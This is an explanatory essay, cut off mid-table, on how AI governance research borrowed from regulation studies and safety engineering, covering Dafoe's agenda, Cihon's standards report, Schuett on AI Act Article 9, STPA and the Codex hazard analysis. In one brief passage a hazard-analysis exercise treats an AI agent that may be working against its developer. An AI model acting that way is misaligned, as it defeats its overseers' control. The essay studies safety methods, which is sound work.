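# How AI governance research drew on law, regulation studies and safety engineering after 2021

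## What the older disciplines offered and what AI governance research used before 2021

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or come close to the most capable ones of their time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was frontier AI in 2020 but is far behind the frontier now. A system that does one job, such as reading X-rays, is not frontier AI, however well it does that job.

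Research on governing frontier AI developed in the late 2010s in a few small groups, most visibly at the University of Oxford. By then, two older disciplines had spent decades on related problems. Regulation studies, a field within law and political science, examines how authorities design and enforce rules and how firms evade them. Safety engineering is the practice of finding and controlling the ways a technical system could cause harm. From 2021, people from both disciplines began to work on frontier AI, and governance researchers began to use their tools.

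### What regulation scholars and safety engineers study

Regulation scholars study the choice between different kinds of rules. To control smoke from a factory, for example, a government can require a particular filter, limit the smoke and leave the method to the owner, or require the owner to write a plan for controlling smoke and send an inspector to check that the factory follows it. Scholars call the third approach management-based regulation. The filter goes out of date, the limit is worthless if nobody can measure the smoke, and the plan can become mere paperwork. Scholars compare such failures across industries. They also study the regulators, who often depend on the regulated firms for information and may come to share their outlook.

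Safety engineers study how accidents could happen. They may work backwards from an explosion to every combination of faults that could produce it, or forwards from one broken part to its effects. They distinguish safety from reliability. A valve that opens every time it receives the signal is reliable, but it will still release gas onto a worker if the signal comes at the wrong moment. The wider field of safety science studies accidents and organisations, and looks at staffing, training, commercial pressure and management habits as well as the machine.

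### Hazard, risk and the five stages

In safety work, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition of risk, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, with a broader one in the general standard ISO 31000. There, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. For frontier AI, the paper gives priority to the narrower definition because it concerns harm to people.

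Risk management is the cycle that brings a risk down to an acceptable level. Standards divide the cycle differently, but Ziosi and colleagues find five stages in most of them. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification finds the sources of risk, the events that could follow and the controls already in place. Analysis estimates likelihood and consequences. Evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risk until it meets them. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue through all five stages.

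A petrol depot makes the stages concrete (the figures are invented).

1. Planning. The operator decides to look at one tank, its pump and the houses beyond the fence. The criterion is that a fire able to kill people in those houses should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.
2. Identification. The petrol is the hazard. The event to fear is an overfilled tank that spills, forms a cloud of vapour and ignites. The existing control is a worker who watches a gauge and stops the pump.
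3. Analysis. Staff fill the tank 100 times a year, and the worker misses the mark once in 1,000 fills, so the tank overflows about once in ten years. One spill in 100 ignites. That makes one fire in 1,000 years.
4. Evaluation. The risk is 100 times too high.
5. Mitigation. The operator fits an automatic switch that closes the inlet valve when the petrol gets too high. The switch fails once in every 200 times it has to act, which brings the estimate to one fire in 200,000 years and meets the criterion.

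The last multiplication holds only if the switch and the gauge fail independently. If they share a power supply, one fault can disable both, and the true figure may be much worse than the calculated one. Much of safety engineering involves looking for such shared causes. An insurance policy would not have helped either. General risk standards allow a firm to "treat" a risk by passing its cost to someone else, but Ziosi and colleagues leave that option out because it does not reduce the harm.

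A frontier safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a company might test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and commit to tighter security or a delayed release if it does. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, so safety engineers had none to examine before 2021.

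### The 2018 research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) did more than any other document to define the field's questions. It came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with the long-term future and large-scale risks, and defines the subject as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, including robust totalitarianism, war between great powers and superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values. Allan Dafoe was then an assistant professor of political science at Yale as well as an Oxford researcher. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the new Oxford governance group at almost a dozen people.

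Dafoe divides the work into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make them safe, which he compares to the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers inequality, surveillance, international competition and arms races, which correspond to the quarrels among property developers, residents and businesses. "AI ideal governance" covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which correspond to the city's master plan.

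The founding agenda lists the expertise each cluster needs. The technical work calls for AI research, economic modelling, forecasting and the history of technology, with some neuroscience. The political work calls for specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security. Designing institutions calls for political science, political economy and the study of constitutions, and the question of values calls for ethics, psychology and the study of religion. Dafoe wrote that the field should learn and recruit from these disciplines "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", and added that hardly anyone had yet applied them to AI. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk at Stanford, said the work must draw on all of social science and policy expertise.

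The institutional models it discusses at length are international. Dafoe considers four kinds of third-party body that could help avoid or end an arms race, from least to most powerful: an agency that sets safety standards; one that also rules on violations and authorises sanctions, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency; one that can enforce the rules itself; and one that takes over the dangerous technology altogether, as some proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Domestic regulation appears in a section on public opinion, where Dafoe asks what might provoke "overly reactive policy and regulation".

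Dafoe also draws on accident research, chiefly in the notes. He compares the safety of AI with that of bridges, car brakes, hospital procedures and nuclear plants, and cites two classics of safety science. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that systems with complex interactions and little slack will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* studies near-disasters with American nuclear weapons. Dafoe also lists cases of firms causing disasters or deceiving their overseers (Enron, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Volkswagen's emissions fraud), but uses them as an analogy for an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, whereas a regulation scholar would have read them as cases about regulators.

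In the agenda, Dafoe uses "AI safety" for the technical side of building safe systems and "AI governance" for the institutions around them, and suggests that the two together can cover all the work needed. Safety engineering in other industries includes both. The depot's switch is a piece of equipment, but somebody has to set the criterion, test the switch every year and have the authority to stop the pump.

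### The 2019 report on standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), from the same Oxford centre, examined the narrower question of whether international standards, and the bodies that already write them, can help govern AI research and development. This was an unusual subject. According to the centre's summary of the paper, AI policy analysis at the time tended to concentrate on national strategies, new international initiatives and the policies of individual companies.

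According to the biography printed with a later article, Cihon (2019) in *AI & Global Governance*, Peter Cihon's field is global private regulation, meaning rules that companies and non-governmental bodies make and that spread across borders. Cihon's report accordingly relies on political scientists who study standard-setting, such as Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, and David Vogel. Of the early texts from the Oxford centre discussed here, it is the closest to regulation studies.

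Its main analytical tool, Cihon's distinction between network standards and enforced standards, comes from that literature. Network standards spread by themselves because everyone gains from matching everyone else; a telephone is more useful if it can reach other makes of telephone. In game theory terms, they solve a coordination game, in which no party has a reason to deviate once the standard exists. Enforced standards address a prisoner's dilemma, so they need someone to check compliance and a way to reward or punish. Each factory, for example, saves money by ignoring a pollution standard whatever the other factories do. Either kind of standard can apply to a product or to the way an organisation manages its work.

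| Cihon's typology | Applies to a product | Applies to a management process |
|---|---|---|
| Network standard | Wi-Fi connections; shipping container sizes | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| Enforced standard | Paper from sustainable forests; the EU's CE safety mark | Environmental management (ISO 14001); functional safety in road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

A safety standard for basic AI research belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, and Cihon expects it to be the hardest kind to establish, because it imposes costs for the benefit of outsiders and governs work far from any sale, where customers exert little pressure. A precedent is the environmental standard ISO 14001, which had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries by 2017, even though certifying a single site could cost more than $100,000. It had not, however, solved the larger environmental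 problems.

The report discusses safety engineering only briefly. Cihon describes functional safety standards as processes for assessing risks in operation and reducing them to tolerable levels, and notes that carmakers and nuclear regulators use versions of one generic standard, IEC 61508. These standards do not apply directly to cutting-edge research, Cihon says, but the report draws on them to sketch what an AI safety standard might look like. At first, researchers would fill in a checklist before starting a project, recording a precise specification, the steps taken to make the system robust and the methods of assurance. Later, one standard would sort projects into risk categories, as functional safety standards do, and another would set out the practices for each category. Others would cover monitoring and certification, perhaps by tracking laboratories' use of large amounts of computing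 power. Cihon also proposes a common way of measuring what AI systems can do. Each proposal gets a page or less, and Cihon offers both as prototypes. The report mostly takes from older fields the institution of the standard, with its committees, certificates and trade rules, and much less of the engineering that determines what a safety standard requires.

Cihon found that among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into the main international work on AI standards, and none sat on its British counterpart. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cited Cihon's report five years later for the point that AI standards work had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns.

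### A count of the literature in 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), three computer scientists at the University of Zagreb, published *AI safety*, a bibliometric study that counted publications by topic and year. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about nine in ten of the sampled results were relevant. Under "AI policy" they found no significant amount of work before 2018 and strong growth in the two years after that. The total was so small that they saw no point in ranking the journals, although they had ranked them for technical safety and for ethics.

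Juric and colleagues concluded that research into concrete AI policies was severely lacking, but their method gives this conclusion limited support. In the body of the paper, they write that there were already many papers on AI governance but that specific policy suggestions were missing. That is a judgement about content, which a count of titles cannot establish, and they state that they did not read all the papers they covered. They also searched for policy work using only two phrases, "AI policy" and "AI governance". A law review article on "regulating artificial intelligence" or an engineering paper on "assurance of machine learning" would not have been counted as policy work unless one of those phrases appeared in its record. They warn that their search terms may have led to under- or overestimates, and that much of the interesting work on AI safety appeared only as preprints or blog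 posts.

The study is therefore good evidence that the literature under those two names was new and small, but weak evidence of how much anyone knew about regulating or assuring AI.

### Scholarship that already existed elsewhere

Some work on AI governance before 2021 drew on law and regulation studies. Matthew Scherer's "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" appeared in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016, two years before Dafoe's agenda. Scherer proposed a specialised agency for AI and lower liability for developers who submitted their systems for certification. Julia Black, a leading scholar of regulation, and Andrew Murray, a specialist in internet law, both at the London School of Economics, published "Regulating AI and Machine Learning" in 2019, with the stated aim of setting an agenda for regulators.

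In 2018 the University of York, long a centre for research on safety-critical computing, set up its Assuring Autonomy International Programme to study assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe, for robots and other autonomous systems. In 2019 two York computer scientists, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, and Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory surveyed the methods available for machine learning in "Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle". They examined what evidence a developer could produce at each stage, from data collection through training and verification to deployment. York's engineers were also familiar with the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, which reached frontier AI only in 2024. Their examples were mostly systems with a defined job, such as self-driving cars, whereas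 a general-purpose model has no such job to test against.

There were a few links between these communities. Cihon cites Scherer twice, once for the agency and once for the liability bargain. Dafoe cites a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas that applied Perrow's theory of accidents to the regulation of AI. Juric and colleagues cite an article by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr from the *Administrative Law Review*, which they class with Dafoe's agenda as a survey of AI policy, and a 2013 paper by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence". Most of these links are footnotes or bibliography entries. Several communities had relevant knowledge, but evidence that they regularly exchanged it is much harder to find.

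### Four tests of change

Four things show how much this changed after 2021: who does the work, which tools researchers borrow, what they cite, and what companies do and laws require. Each can change without the others, so no single one is enough to measure the overall change.

Few people worked in AI governance at the start of this period. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an online overview from around January 2022, gives a rough guess of about 60 people working in the field out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. This is one author's figure for one part of the field, and it leaves out people like Black and the York engineers, but it indicates the scale. Evidence of a change after 2021 would be lawyers, regulation scholars and safety engineers joining such groups or beginning to publish on frontier AI from their own departments.

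Researchers who borrow a tool from another discipline may keep only part of it. They can adopt the term "risk threshold", for example, without any method for estimating the risk. Even in 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described the application of risk management and system safety engineering to frontier AI as comparatively limited, though they pointed to recent work that adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation.

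Citations are the easiest of the four to count and also to misread, because a count doesn't show how much a paper relies on the work it cites. Dafoe's note on Perrow counts as a link to safety science, as would a paper that based its whole argument on Perrow's theory. Later bibliometric studies have better data than the Zagreb group had, but they share this weakness.

Use in company practice and law is the most demanding test of a tool, because researchers can write about one for years without affecting any decision about a model. At the end of 2020 there was almost no such use. No developer had published a frontier safety framework, and no statute imposed special duties on frontier models.

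## Lawyers and system-safety engineers enter by separate routes, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 and 2022, lawyers and safety engineers began to work on the risks of advanced AI, but they wrote for different readers. The lawyers followed moral philosophers into the subject, while the engineers brought methods from aviation, nuclear power and defence.

### The Legal Priorities Project

The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI, started in 2020. The idea for it arose in 2018 in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, according to the online reference entry *Institute for Law and AI*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses research to look for ways to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think protecting people in the far future is one of the best ways to do that.

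In January 2021 Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues published the project's agenda, *Legal priorities research* (2021). They argued that legal scholars should ask which problems most deserve their time, but rarely do. The agenda listed four focus areas (artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research about research) and two for later, space governance and animal law. Peter Cihon, who wrote the 2019 Oxford report on standards, was among those who commented on drafts.

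On AI, the agenda offered a list of promising research projects and a guide to the literature. In the work that followed, one visiting fellow in 2021 studied what competition agencies could do about AI and whether regulating AI needs a theory that reaches beyond single states. Matthijs Maas asked how feasible it is to delay or restrain a dangerous technology, and which legal interventions would matter under different assumptions about AI's development. Christoph Winter and two co-authors wrote about aligning an artificial judge with human values. These are legal questions about a technology that did not yet exist, and a regulator in 2021 could have used few of the answers.

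The Legal Priorities Project also trained researchers through a summer fellowship of eight to ten weeks, which took six people from 72 applicants in 2020 and 15 from 148 in 2021. In 2022 it added a one-week summer institute in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. The institute received 473 applications and admitted 35 people from 18 countries. Of the applicants, 402 had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, and 14 of them were admitted. That was about 3.5% of newcomers, compared with about 30% of applicants who already knew the ideas. The programme covered climate change, biological risks and career planning as well as AI governance.

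In 2022 the project had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers and spent about $1.1 million. Only two of the ten academic papers at the top of its list for that year were about AI. It advertised three posts but filled only one, because most of the well-qualified lawyers who applied were new to its priorities. It planned to make AI risk central to its work in 2023, and that focus lasted. In the summer of 2026, the Institute for Law and AI published work on the regulation of AI agents and on whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law.

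Maas, who joined the staff after the 2021 fellowship, had applied Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to AI regulation in 2018, so the project did employ someone who knew safety science. Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the agenda, moved in 2022 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Dafoe's group at Oxford, and worked there on a law that was already in draft.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

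In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first attempt by a major jurisdiction to regulate AI comprehensively. The draft banned a few uses of AI, imposed almost no duties on most systems, and regulated a middle category of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications. Article 9 was a form of management-based regulation, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system.

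Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, went through Article 9 of the draft Act clause by clause and found almost no earlier literature on it. The draft left most of its terms undefined, but its procedure closely resembled the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for committees that write safety standards. Schuett therefore took the missing definitions from the guide. On this reading, the provider works through a loop, first identifying the known and foreseeable risks, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is when people use the system as intended or misuse it in predictable ways. If a risk is too high, the provider reduces it and estimates again. If no measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level, development and deployment must stop. Schuett infers this last rule from the logic of the loop, as Article 9 does not state it.

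The measures come in a fixed order, which also follows Guide 51. If a language model produces abusive text, the provider should first try to change the model itself, for instance by training it further. If some of the problem remains, the provider adds a safeguard, such as a filter on the output. It relies on warning and training users only after these two steps.

The scheme depends heavily on how "foreseeable" and "acceptable" are defined. A firm needs to know when it may stop looking for risks, but a lax test of foreseeability would let it cause a disaster and then claim that nobody could have predicted it. Schuett proposes that the effort required of a firm should grow with the possible harm, so that a provider could hardly ever excuse a catastrophe as unforeseeable. Guide 51 ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, which gives an engineer no figure to design to. Schuett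 treats how to set such thresholds as an open problem, and providers would have to choose their own until official standards settled it.

The standard weakness of management-based regulation is that a firm can comply on paper by setting its own criterion and then checking itself against it. Two of Schuett's three proposed amendments to the article address this. One would add rules on how a company organises its risk work, compatible with the three lines model, which divides risk duties between business staff, risk staff and independent auditors. Another would require the provider to evaluate whether its risk management works, most obviously through internal audit. The third would clarify that the article covers risks to individuals and society, not just to the firm. Fines could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, though Schuett expected actual fines to be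 far lower.

For frontier AI, the larger gap in the draft AI Act was its scope. The draft classified systems by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The French and Czech presidencies of the EU Council, the body of national ministers, proposed extending Article 9 to general-purpose systems, while amendments in the European Parliament ranged from including them to excluding them from the Act entirely. Schuett did not try to settle the dispute. The final Act of 2024 kept Article 9 for high-risk systems and set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

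### Leveson's lessons

Guide 51, which builds probability into its definition of risk, represents one tradition in safety work. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads another. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) treats safety as a matter of control. In her view, accidents happen when nothing in the system, human or mechanical, keeps its behaviour within safe limits. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, applied seven lessons from the book to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

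High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and the other lessons depend on this one. The valve that opens on every signal is reliable, but it is unsafe if it releases gas onto a worker. A well-designed system, meanwhile, can stay safe when a part breaks. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crimes will occur. Engineers can correct the statistical bias in its output, and the software may then perform as specified. But if officers already over-police a neighbourhood, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version. Testing the model will not reveal the fault, because it lies in the feedback loop between the model, the police and the data.

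Article 9 required testing partly to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. That part of the testing measures reliability, and on Leveson's view a system could pass it and still be dangerous.

Leveson also defines a hazard more narrowly than Guide 51 does, as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are at their worst. In the petrol depot of the previous section, the hazard is the petrol under Guide 51's definition and the overfull tank under Leveson's. The advantage of the narrower definition is that it identifies something the designer can rule out. The operator cannot run a depot without petrol but can design it so that the tank never overfills.

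Several of the lessons concern how accidents are explained. Investigators like to trace events back to a root cause, and they tend to stop at the last person who touched the controls. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against the boredom of watching a machine work. Dobbe follows Leveson in concluding that an operator's error is a product of the operator's surroundings, and that an organisation intent on blame will not hear about the next problem in time.

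Another lesson is that safety margins wear away under pressure to cut costs, so somebody must keep watching the system after launch, through audits, incident investigations and channels for staff reports. Software has no physical limits such as the strength of steel, so its makers keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole. Leveson attributes nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding two decades to flawed requirements (what people asked the software to do) rather than to coding errors. Dobbe applies this to large language models and calls them "unsafe by design" because nobody has managed to impose reasonable safety requirements on something so flexible.

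The most contentious lesson, at least when set beside Schuett's reading of Article 9, is that probability may be a poor way to understand risk. Dobbe objects that a single number combines many different dangerous situations without describing any of them, so nobody designs against them. The depot calculation had this flaw because it left out the shared power supply. But a regulator who must decide whether a risk is low enough still needs a way to measure it, and Leveson's method does not provide one.

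Dobbe argues from cases and principles, and most of the cases involve driver-assistance systems, aircraft or government software with a defined job. The chapter contains no worked analysis of a language model. Dobbe also warns that these strategies don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems, because their flexibility makes it hard to say what the controls should be.

### How STPA works

Leveson turned this view into a procedure called system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts have used it in NASA's space programme, nuclear power and aviation. It needs no failure rates, so it suits a new technology with no accident record. In an invented example, a medical clinic uses a language model to answer patients' messages at night. The model can reply itself or pass the message to the nurse on duty.

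1. **Losses.** The analysts ask the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. Here the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
2. **Hazards.** They look for states of the system that could lead to the loss. The hazard is that an urgent message waits more than 15 minutes before a clinician reads it. Turned round, it becomes a constraint: a clinician must read every urgent message within 15 minutes.
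3. **Control structure.** They draw who controls what, and what each controller learns in return. The developer updates the model. The clinic's manager writes the model's instructions and the staff rota. The model decides which messages reach the nurse, and the nurse treats the patient or calls an ambulance. Complaints, logs and patients' replies travel back up.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** They take each action in the drawing and ask in which of four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for one action.
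5. **Causal scenarios.** For each unsafe action, they work out why a controller might take it, or why a correct action might have no effect.

| Way of being unsafe | The model's action: alert the nurse to a message |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model answers a message about chest pain by itself |
| Present when it does harm | The model sends the nurse every question about opening hours, and the nurse stops reading the alerts |
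| Badly timed | The model asks the patient ten questions before it alerts the nurse |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model withdraws the alert when the patient writes "a bit better now" |

The method differs most from testing the model in its last step. In one scenario for the missing alert, the patient writes "indigestion again" and the model takes the words at face value. A test with realistic messages might catch that. In another, the manager has told the model to send fewer alerts because the nurses complained about false alarms, which is the drift that Leveson warns of. In a third, the model sends the alert correctly and the messaging system delivers it, but the rota changed that afternoon and the nurse has gone home, so the patient still waits even though every component has worked. The drawing shows this gap because it has no line from the nurse back to the model to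 confirm that anyone has read the alert. The remedy is to require the system to telephone a second clinician and tell the patient to call an ambulance if nobody confirms an alert within five minutes.

Dobbe adds four conditions that any controller must meet. It needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how the process behaves. The clinic's language model fails the observation condition because it cannot tell whether the nurse is there. Dobbe finds all four conditions missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk scores. The controllers in that system received no information about how false accusations affected families.

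STPA has its own weaknesses. Analysts must decide where the system ends, and they can find only the scenarios they think to ask about, though the four-way question helps them think of more.

### A hazard analysis inside OpenAI

While Dobbe was arguing for system safety, engineers at the frontier developer OpenAI were already trying out a hazard analysis. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the company's code-writing model Codex, included a section on hazards that cited Leveson. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) published the full method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Heidy Khlaaf had done the work at OpenAI but had left by the time the 2022 paper appeared.

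The method follows a kind of system hazard analysis older than STPA and takes its probability scale from a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E. One of the team's two changes for language models was to measure Codex's abilities first. A hazard analysis normally begins with engineers who know what the machine can do, but nobody knew this about Codex. The team found that Codex could keep track of two or three related variables in a program, struggled with four or more, and never correctly wrote programs in which several processes must run at once without interfering.

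Khlaaf and colleagues also added harms to the standard severity categories, which cover deaths, injuries, lost equipment and environmental damage. The additions were incitement and radicalisation, discrimination, and errors of judgement that follow from false information. They then gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determines who may accept the risk. A hazard rated 2B is unacceptable and operations must stop. A 2C needs a decision by senior management, and a 4C needs no review.

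In the published examples, the team rated the danger that Codex would write code with harmful biases, such as code that assumes only two genders, at 2B. Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation and better data lowered the rating to 2C. The danger that Codex would continue a programmer's buggy code with more bugs also went from 2B to 2C. The danger that it would help hostile groups build weapons systems started at 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not yet handle so large a design. Limits on use changed that rating to 3E, which lowered the severity but left the probability the same. This is odd, because a cap on requests would seem to reduce the chance of building a weapon rather than the harm the weapon could do.

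The ratings are expert judgements arranged in a matrix. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they often had no quantitative data, and that it was still unclear how far each safeguard lowers a rating. Their larger achievement was to write down which losses counted, name the level of management that had to sign off on each risk, and link every safeguard to a particular hazard and a way of verifying it.

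### What thirty practitioners thought

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people in AI companies would use such methods. Shalaleh Rismani, the lead author, interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, all of whom assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. A typical interview lasted an hour. The first half covered the person's current work. In the second half, Rismani explained two methods for about five minutes each, then discussed each for ten, alternating the order from one interview to the next.

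One of the methods was STPA, illustrated with a new surgical technique. The other was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that starts from a system's parts. An engineer assessing a car tyre, for example, lists each way it can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA is a reliability tool, so pairing it with STPA matched the distinction between reliability and safety at the centre of Leveson's work.

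The practices the interviewees described were improvised. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but people used several definitions of risk, and product teams could opt out of some reviews. One analyst said of the job, "what we do is not aligned with a corporation". Product teams earned credit for launches, and the people who found a risk often had no power to make anyone fix it.

They strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure, and many liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and places the model among other systems. But they worried that STPA, which was less familiar than FMEA, would need more training and more cooperation between teams. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Several asked how either method could work for a system with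 no defined application, such as a large language model. Such systems also caused problems for the scope of Article 9.

Rismani and colleagues present these findings as first impressions, and the study supports no more than that. None of the interviewees was a safety engineer, and nobody carried out an analysis. The team found its first candidates through its own networks, most of the companies were large multinationals, and several team members worked at Google. The study shows that specialists in responsible AI were open to the methods, but it did not test whether the methods find hazards that other approaches miss. A smaller interview study earlier in 2022, by Nikolas Martelaro and two colleagues with eight participants, had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both teams saw the industry's pace and incentives as an obstacle. Rismani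 and colleagues note that when makers of cars and medical devices took up safety engineering, both the companies and the regulation changed.

### STPA on frontier systems, 2024 to 2026

In "From Silos to Systems" (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon took up the question about systems without a defined use. They ran STPA on three kinds of machine learning, including a generative model of the type behind chatbots, and found that STPA's main steps still applied with a few adaptations.

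Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in "Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA" (2025). Mylius observed that frontier companies had published safety frameworks without detailing a structured way to find hazards. As a test, Mylius took a scenario that other researchers had already analysed in a safety case sketch, in which the developer guards against an AI agent that may be working against it. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced a selection of them to their causes, finding causal factors that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to capability tests and thresholds, and expects language models to do some of the laborious listing. The evidence is a single exercise on paper, without the trial needed to support a claim about missed hazards, in which separate teams would analyse the same system with and without STPA.

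AI agents may suit STPA better than chatbots, because each time an agent uses a tool it takes a control action that an analyst can list. "Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents" (2026) proposes applying STPA to an agent's workflow to derive safety requirements, then turning those into rules, enforced by software, about where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. In the clinic, such a rule could stop the model from closing a conversation before a nurse has confirmed an open alert. These rules are constraints in Leveson's sense, and they hold whether or not the model behaves reliably.

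### Who cited whom

In the main works of 2022, the lawyers and the engineers rarely cited each other. Schuett cites no work by Leveson, Dobbe or Khlaaf, although Dobbe's chapter had been public since early that year and Leveson's book for a decade. Neither Dobbe nor Khlaaf and colleagues cite Schuett or the Legal Priorities Project, and Rismani and colleagues do not cite Schuett. Timing partly explains the engineers' omissions, since Schuett's article on Article 9 came out in December 2022, after all three engineering papers, but the Legal Priorities Project's agenda had been available since January 2021.

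The engineers were only loosely connected. All three papers cite Leveson. Rismani and colleagues also cite Dobbe, but they do not mention Khlaaf and colleagues' hazard analysis of Codex, which does not cite Dobbe.

The two groups overlapped mainly in the work they cited. Dobbe cites the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, as do Rismani and colleagues. Schuett, like Khlaaf and colleagues, cites a 2021 survey of harms from language models by Laura Weidinger and co-authors, and a paper on correcting a model's behaviour with further training. Schuett also relies on engineers' knowledge throughout, but takes it from ISO guides, which do not mention the dispute over probability. The article bases its interpretation on a definition of risk that one school of safety engineering rejects, and does not tell readers about that disagreement.

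Four bibliographies are a small sample, and people can know work they do not cite. The two groups' professional circles certainly overlapped. Two members of the Legal Priorities Project's board at the end of 2022, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI, where Khlaaf had built the hazard analysis. Haydn Belfield, who commented on both the project's agenda and Schuett's article, had co-written a long 2020 report on trustworthy AI with Khlaaf and many others.

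## The three lines model and other company risk tools, 2022 to 2024

Schuett's article on the AI Act suggested that Article 9 should require something compatible with the three lines model, but it did not explain what the model would look like inside an AI company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), also from December 2022, addresses that question. It starts from an ordinary management problem, in which researchers, lawyers and a governance team may all deal with risk, but each may assume that a particular danger is somebody else's job. Banks had this problem too, and most of them use the three lines model to deal with it.

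### How the model works in a bank

In a bank, the first line is the staff who make the loans and their managers. They take the risks, so they are responsible for managing them. The second line is specialists in departments such as risk and compliance, who set lending limits, advise the lenders and challenge them when a loan looks bad. The third line is internal audit, which makes no loans and sets no limits. It checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. External auditors and government supervisors are outside all three lines.

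Nobody is sure where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories that it originated in the military, sport or quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, suggested something similar. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became popular only after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, when supervisors started recommending it to banks.

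The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020, dropping "of defense" from the name. Its announcement, *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), justified the change by saying that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. Zack, in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, a commentary for compliance professionals, welcomed the revision partly because it allows for blurring between the lines. Schuett mostly uses the 2020 version but keeps the old name, which fits the paper's concern with harm to people and society rather than a company's business prospects.

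### Which teams Schuett puts in each line

Schuett had in mind medium-sized research labs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and big technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft.

| Line | Who is in it | What they do | How the board hears from them |
|---|---|---|---|
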